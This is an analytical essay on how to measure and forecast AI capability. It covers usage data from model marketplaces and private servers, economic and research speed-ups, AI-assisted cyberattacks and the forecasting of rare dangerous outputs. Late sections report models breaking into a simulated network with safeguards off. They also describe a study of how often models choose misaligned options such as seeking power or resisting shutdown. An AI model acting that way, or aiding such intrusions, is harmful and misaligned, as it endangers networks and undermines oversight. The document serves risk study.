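Another statistic from Tunguz, however, shows use shifting away from the frontier. Among the ranked models, the share of tokens that went to models within 10% of the week's best score fell from 17.5% in the three months from November 2025 to 14.6% in the three months to late May 2026. The two findings can both be true, because the typical model in use can improve while a smaller share of use goes to the best models.

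### A small and unusual corner of the market

These OpenRouter figures cover a small part of the world's AI use. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter at 1% to 2% of global token volume. That is a rough figure from a news summary, but a comparison with Azure also suggests that OpenRouter's share is small. Azure's AI service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in all of 2025.

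If OpenRouter's share is 2%, moving every OpenRouter token from a model below the global median to one above it would shift that median by at most two percentiles. The surge of Chinese open models on OpenRouter could therefore be real and still barely show up in global use.

OpenRouter's customers are also unlike most AI users. They are mainly app developers, many at young companies, and they use nearly half of their tokens for programming. The data leave out chat apps such as ChatGPT, as well as companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies may well use stronger models. YipitData, which sells market data, found that OpenRouter's customers moved to cheaper models much faster than large companies, which still preferred frontier models.

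But even customers of the leading companies mostly use models other than the most capable one. Tunguz cites figures for the summer of 2026 from Ramp, which tracks business spending. A month after its launch, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses used and 11% of what they spent with Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive mainline model, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that use on Azure was not concentrated on the best models. The medians from OpenRouter may not hold elsewhere, but several sources indicate that most use is of models below the frontier.

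### Models on private servers

Marketplace data also exclude people who run models on their own machines. Ollama, a popular program for this, downloads an open-weight model and uses it to respond to requests. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public internet every day for a year, starting in February 2025, for computers running Ollama and requested a list of the models installed on each. On the last day, 16,059 computers responded.

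The most common model was smollm2:135m, which has 135 million parameters. In Epoch AI's table, the smallest model from 2025 or 2026 whose name includes its size is about 150 times larger. Smollm2:135m made up 8% of all the entries on the servers' lists. Each server listed about four models on average, so it was on roughly 31% of servers on a typical day. The second most common model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters.

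The scan counted installed models but could not detect whether anyone used them, so it doesn't show that the typical person with a private server relies on a 135-million-parameter model. At 271 megabytes, smollm2:135m is a convenient download for checking that a new server works, and the owner may then use a larger model for all the real work. The servers also had no password, and Ollama lets anyone who can reach such a server install models on it, so someone other than the owner may have installed some of the copies. The third most common model, nomic-embed-text, turns text into numbers for use in search and doesn't write text, so a scale of general capability doesn't apply to it.

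The servers are also unusual. When installed normally on a personal computer, Ollama accepts requests only from that computer, so the scan missed most home users. It found machines that someone had opened to the internet, often by accident. Many were rented in data centres, and 26% of the internet addresses appeared on only one day.

The scan is better evidence of how rarely people update. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions of Ollama that lacked the fixes for five security flaws. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of these addresses had upgraded. Most of the rest had disappeared or were still running an outdated version. People who don't install security fixes are probably slow to install better models too.

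Even complete records of use can fail to show how capable the median model is. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of anonymized records from one hosting platform, covering 6.1 billion requests to 9,174 models. More than half of these models were private, including versions that users had trained further for their own purposes. No public leaderboard tests private models, so they cannot be ranked against the rest, and the median model on that platform could be excellent at a specialized task or an experiment that its user abandoned.

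### When everyone gains and the median falls

A usage-weighted median can also fall without anyone switching to a worse model. Suppose 100 people use a model that scores 60. A year later, they have all switched to one that scores 66, and 200 new users have started with a free model that scores 40. If everyone uses their model equally, the median falls from 60 to 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
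| The 100 existing users | 60 | 66 |
| The 200 newcomers | no AI | 40 |
| Mean among users | 60 | 48.7 |
| Median among users | 60 | 40 |
| Median of all 300 people | no AI | 40 |

Everyone is better off, assuming a model that scores 40 is more useful than none. Yet the mean among users falls by more than 11 points and the median by 20, because the new users outnumber the existing ones. This is a composition effect, in which an average changes because the group being counted changes. The last row avoids this effect because it includes the same 300 people both times.

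If the 200 newcomers stopped using AI the following year, the median among users would rise from 40 back to 66, even though no one's model had improved.

Composition effects could easily dominate the real figures, because use is growing fast. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that traffic from the marketplace's leading developers grew 11-fold in the year to April 2026. If the original customers had kept their use constant, they would account for only 9% of the later total. Even if they had all switched to the best model, or to the worst, the median would still have depended almost entirely on the new traffic.

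The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July 2026, and Vercel attributes the whole fall to companies' choice of models. The average price of an OpenAI token dropped to 58% of its June level, because 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family. A company that gave Nano a large new job would have contributed to that drop even if it kept all its existing work on a better model.

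However, some companies did change their existing use of models. Among teams with substantial traffic in both months, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. The median team's cost per token fell by only 2.9%, much less than the overall average did, so the biggest changes came from a minority of teams or from those with the most traffic. Vercel compared the same teams' prices in both months. The same comparison for capability would show whether existing users are moving to more or less capable models, and would test the fifth premise much more directly than a median for the whole market.

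The mix of tasks affects the average score, as does the mix of people. In a market that consisted only of programming (average score 0.51) and translation (0.32), the overall average would rise from 0.40 to 0.43 if programming grew from 40% to 60% of the tokens, even if every programmer and translator kept using the same model.

Counting tokens also distorts the picture, because some models produce far more of them than others. Suppose two people each complete one task a day, one with a reasoning model that scores 60 and produces 10,000 tokens, the other with a model that scores 40 and produces 1,000. The models have equal weight by task, but the reasoning model accounts for 91% of use by token, so the median score by token is 60. As reasoning models and agents spread, the median token can therefore improve faster than the median task. This may account for some of the rise from 0.30 to 0.44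 during 2025.

### How much of a model people use

Two people with the same subscription can also get very different results. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them a "capability overhang". To measure it, OpenAI compared how many reasoning tokens, which a model generates before it answers, different Plus subscribers used. The Plus plan costs $20 a month and gives all subscribers the same access to reasoning models.

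A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore seem both to send more messages and to ask for more work in each one. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and more than five times as many per message.

Access doesn't guarantee use. Even among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, at least once a month, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis. People who never turn reasoning on don't benefit when a reasoning model sets a new record.

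But using seven times as many reasoning tokens doesn't make a model seven times as capable. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, using 11 times as many output tokens raised its score by only 8 points. If the score rises by the same amount each time the tokens double, a threefold increase would add about 4 points. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it comes from a different company's model on a set of hard tests. On easy questions, extra reasoning may add nothing.

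Reasoning tokens are a poor proxy for depth of use for other reasons too. A new model that reached the same answers with half as many tokens would make everyone's use look half as deep. A vague question may trigger more reasoning than an expert's precise one. The most active 5% of users of almost any service will be far above the median, whether or not the median user is missing out. Somebody who wants help with emails and recipes may already be getting everything they need. Testing this would require rerunning a sample of ordinary users' requests with more reasoning and checking whether the answers improved.

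OpenAI concedes that the measure is imperfect, but argues that it understates the gap because it leaves out the most advanced subscribers and the developers who use its models through other software. The measure also leaves out people who don't pay, so it can't show how far a typical free user is from a typical subscriber. The counts may be accurate, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in claiming that most people should use more reasoning. It sells that reasoning, and the same document promotes its partnerships with governments, including training programmes and wider access to its products.

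## Which measure suits which forecast

Typical capability is the right measure for forecasting how much time software will save an office, because the office saves time on every report the software writes correctly. A forecast of whether AI will prove a theorem should use maximum capability instead, since a mathematician needs to find a proof only once.

### Discovery and AI-driven AI research

Maximum capability matters most for forecasting discoveries. Once one system has helped to prove a theorem, anyone can read the proof, even if no other system could have found it. An Anthropic mathematician used Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the result did not depend on the quality of the median model in use that month.

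AI research could work similarly. If a company's best internal model can invent better training methods, the company can run thousands of copies of it and use their results to build the next model. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, depend on this loop, so they should consider how good the best internal model is and how many copies its developer can run.

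But AI sets most of its records on tasks that a computer can check, and much of the work in research can't be checked that way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their evaluation project, CRUX, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

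The work that AI does badly can hold back everything else. Suppose AI does a share s of research f times faster, and the rest continues at its old speed. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes 4.8 times faster. Making AI a million times faster at the same tasks would raise this only to 5. Extending the hundredfold speed-up to 95% of the work would raise it to 17. Once AI is very fast at checkable tasks, progress on the remaining tasks is a much better guide to the pace of research than new records on the checkable ones.

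The formula assumes that researchers can't avoid the slow tasks, but they might be able to, for instance by running thousands of small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The rejected papers are only a first result, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Still, a record on problems with checkable answers is much better evidence about future proofs than about self-improvement.

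### Economic effects

The economy consists of a huge number of mostly ordinary tasks, so a forecast of economic effects should start from the models people use and how reliable they are. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to write a report and 10 minutes to check one written by AI, and has to start again if the AI's version is wrong. If the AI succeeds with probability p, each report takes the employee an average of

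10 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

At a success rate of 10%, using AI wastes four minutes per report. At 50% it saves 20 minutes, and at 90% it saves 44. If the AI is reliable enough that the employee can stop checking, it saves the full hour. A high pass@100 would be little help, because the employee might have to check up to 100 reports to find a good one.

Current use can also mislead, because it is slow to show changes already on the way. Cheaper models have matched old records within months, so today's record is a reasonable guide to what ordinary models will be able to do in a year or so. Economists similarly use building permits to forecast construction because permits come early, though not every permit becomes a house and the delay varies.

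The median can also mislead about economic effects, because total output is a sum and a few heavy users can contribute most of it. If 5% of users each gain 50 times as much as each of the others, they receive 72% of the total gain, and we can infer almost nothing about that total from the median user's gain. An average weighted by the value of each task would be better, but nobody has good data on that value.

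### The dispute over what sets the pace

Some forecasters extend the trend in record-holding models. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on the original scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend from October 2025 to October 2028 adds 1.65 units, nearly twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They translate the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend or what might slow it.

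The line has predicted progress well so far. A rise of 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the conversion. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 173.4 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 18 points a year. This comparison is also rough because the index's method changed, but if anything the forecast was too slow.

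Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, treats record results in mathematics as an early sign of what AI will do elsewhere. In *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he recalls that models began to solve the hardest problems in a competition for school students in December 2024. Over the next two years, developers turned that ability into useful agents for coding and cybersecurity. Wang now thinks the obstacles to AI greatly surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence.

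Kapoor and colleagues agree that advanced AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would cut the total only from twelve years to eight. They think trials could be shortened, and they want research into how regulators could make testing faster.

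History gives their side some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without making its institutions irrelevant. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement could overturn this framework, but argues that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

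The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Wang's "plumbing" and "experimentation" are also bottlenecks. The main question is how long these bottlenecks last and whether AI can help remove them. An AI agent may be able to connect itself to a company's databases and learn its procedures within days, but it can't do much to speed up a trial that measures how patients are doing after five years. The answer probably differs by industry, with software near one extreme and medicine near the other.

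The trend line's success is in predicting records, so it doesn't settle the dispute. More useful evidence would be the delay between the first model that can do a job and its adoption by half of the businesses that could use it. If that delay keeps shrinking across many industries, forecasts from records will become better guides to economic effects. If it stays at several years while the records keep rising, Kapoor and colleagues are right about what determines how quickly those effects arrive.

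### Misuse

Forecasting misuse requires estimating when the first system will pass a dangerous threshold and how many people will then be able to reach that level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on the first in December 2026. It asked AI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

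AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network ran automated protection software but had no human defenders. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warns that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. The results show what the best models could do for somebody with unrestricted access, so they are the right starting point for a forecast of the worst case.

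The second question matters because a larger group is more likely to include somebody dangerous. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a serious attack if they had the means. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one would attack is 0.1%. With a million people it is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. Restricting the best models to approved users can therefore prevent a lot of harm even after a model has passed the threshold.

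The attacks that defenders saw in autumn 2026 had much more to do with wide access than with record capability. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), an NCSC post of November 24, discusses attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents to probe a network for weaknesses. Security professionals originally used them for authorized tests. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC largely attributes the attackers' greater speed and lower costs to their use of these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

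The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and said the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the agents are faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers working without them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists targets such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. It also reports that the security company Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

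Open models can be useful to attackers without matching frontier models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released within about two months of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with both on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker trying leaked passwords on thousands of systems hardly needs to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

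The NCSC had predicted this kind of spread in an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, which said it was highly likely that AI tools would enable more state and non-state groups to break into networks. A forecaster who had watched only for the first model to defeat a hardened network would have missed this spread.

These attacks are also a reason not to rely on thresholds at all. Attacks increased because they became cheaper, which didn't require open models to pass any obvious danger point. Their success also depends heavily on the victims' defenses, since the NCSC says standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The price of an attempt and the share of organizations with basic weaknesses are probably more useful for forecasting ordinary cybercrime than any capability score. Thresholds make more sense for weapons that could kill many people at once, because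 a single successful user could cause a catastrophe.

### Rare failures at scale

A model's worst response tends to get worse as more people use it, even if the model never changes. Most requests have almost no chance of producing a dangerous answer, but a few oddly worded ones have a much higher chance, and more requests will include more of these. Extra draws make one model's worst response more extreme, just as they do the best score in an industry.

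Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict this from a small test. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They measure p for each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words or by sampling many answers. Then they convert it to a score:

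ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, implies that for many distributions the share of queries above a high score falls off exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, that is a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they find the score that one in *n* queries should exceed and convert it back to a probability.

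Under this model, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
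|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The median query is as harmless in the last row as in the first.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

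The extreme-value method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The difference was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. The extreme-value method was off by a factor of about 6 or 7 and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, so ordinary queries are evidently a poor guide to extreme ones.

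A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that give a model a role, such as medical assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts from the bell curve.

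The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about a thousandfold. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries they were meant to predict, whereas real attackers reword requests that fail. Developers can fix a weakness after the first incidents, though. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, as a warning of how close it is to a failure.

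Small risks matter as well as the worst query, because they add up. A billion queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response would produce about 1,000 bad responses. Yet the model would have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 such queries without a failure, so its developer would learn very little about this risk from a pass.

### What "an AI can do X" means

The answer to a forecasting question such as "Can an AI break into a hardened company network?" depends on which models and conditions count. After AISI's test, the answer is yes if any model counts, under any conditions. The test doesn't settle whether a widely available model can do it with its normal safeguards on. Forecasters who read the question differently could give very different probabilities even if they agree on every fact.

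The software around a model creates a similar ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested it with simple software. The best public result with the same model was 62.2%, using software designed for the benchmark. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting the most out of a model.

Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026. They fitted a straight line to the Arena ratings of record-holding models over time, and an S-curve relating ratings to benchmark scores.

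| Benchmark | Ordinary elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two forecasts for the same month differ by 33 points, and the actual record fell between them. The top score in the leaderboard data that Xu and colleagues analysed in 2026 was 79.2%, about 8 points below the forecast for strong elicitation. That error is smaller than the method's typical error on past data, which was nearly 10 points. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they made no allowance for models that use more computing power to answer, but the strong-elicitation forecast was too optimistic on this benchmark.

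The forecast for ordinary elicitation is harder to check. It was 25 points below the record, but it didn't try to predict the record. A fair test would run the best models of January 2026 in the same simple software. Both forecasts are about frontier models, so even the lower one describes the maximum across models running in ordinary software, rather than typical AI capability.

A clear question would specify the model, its safeguards, the number of attempts, the cost and the required success rate. A forecaster interested in economic effects might ask whether, by the end of 2027, a model on general sale will complete 90% of a set of office tasks on the first attempt for under $10 per task. A question about the worst case for misuse would allow any model, many attempts and no safeguards. These details can change the forecast date by years. For example, requiring 99% success instead of 50%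 might make it about two years later.

| Question | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Will AI prove a famous conjecture? | Best internal system, with many attempts and a proof checker |
| How much will AI speed up AI research? | Share of all research work, including open-ended work, that the best internal system does well |
| How much working time will AI save? | First-attempt success and reliability of the models in use, weighted by the value of each task |
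| When could AI first enable a new kind of attack? | Best system with safeguards off and strong elicitation |
| How many AI-assisted attacks should defenders expect? | Ability and cost of widely available models, and how many organizations have basic weaknesses |
| Will a model ever give a dangerous answer in use? | Highest elicitation probability at the expected number of queries, and the total risk across all of them |
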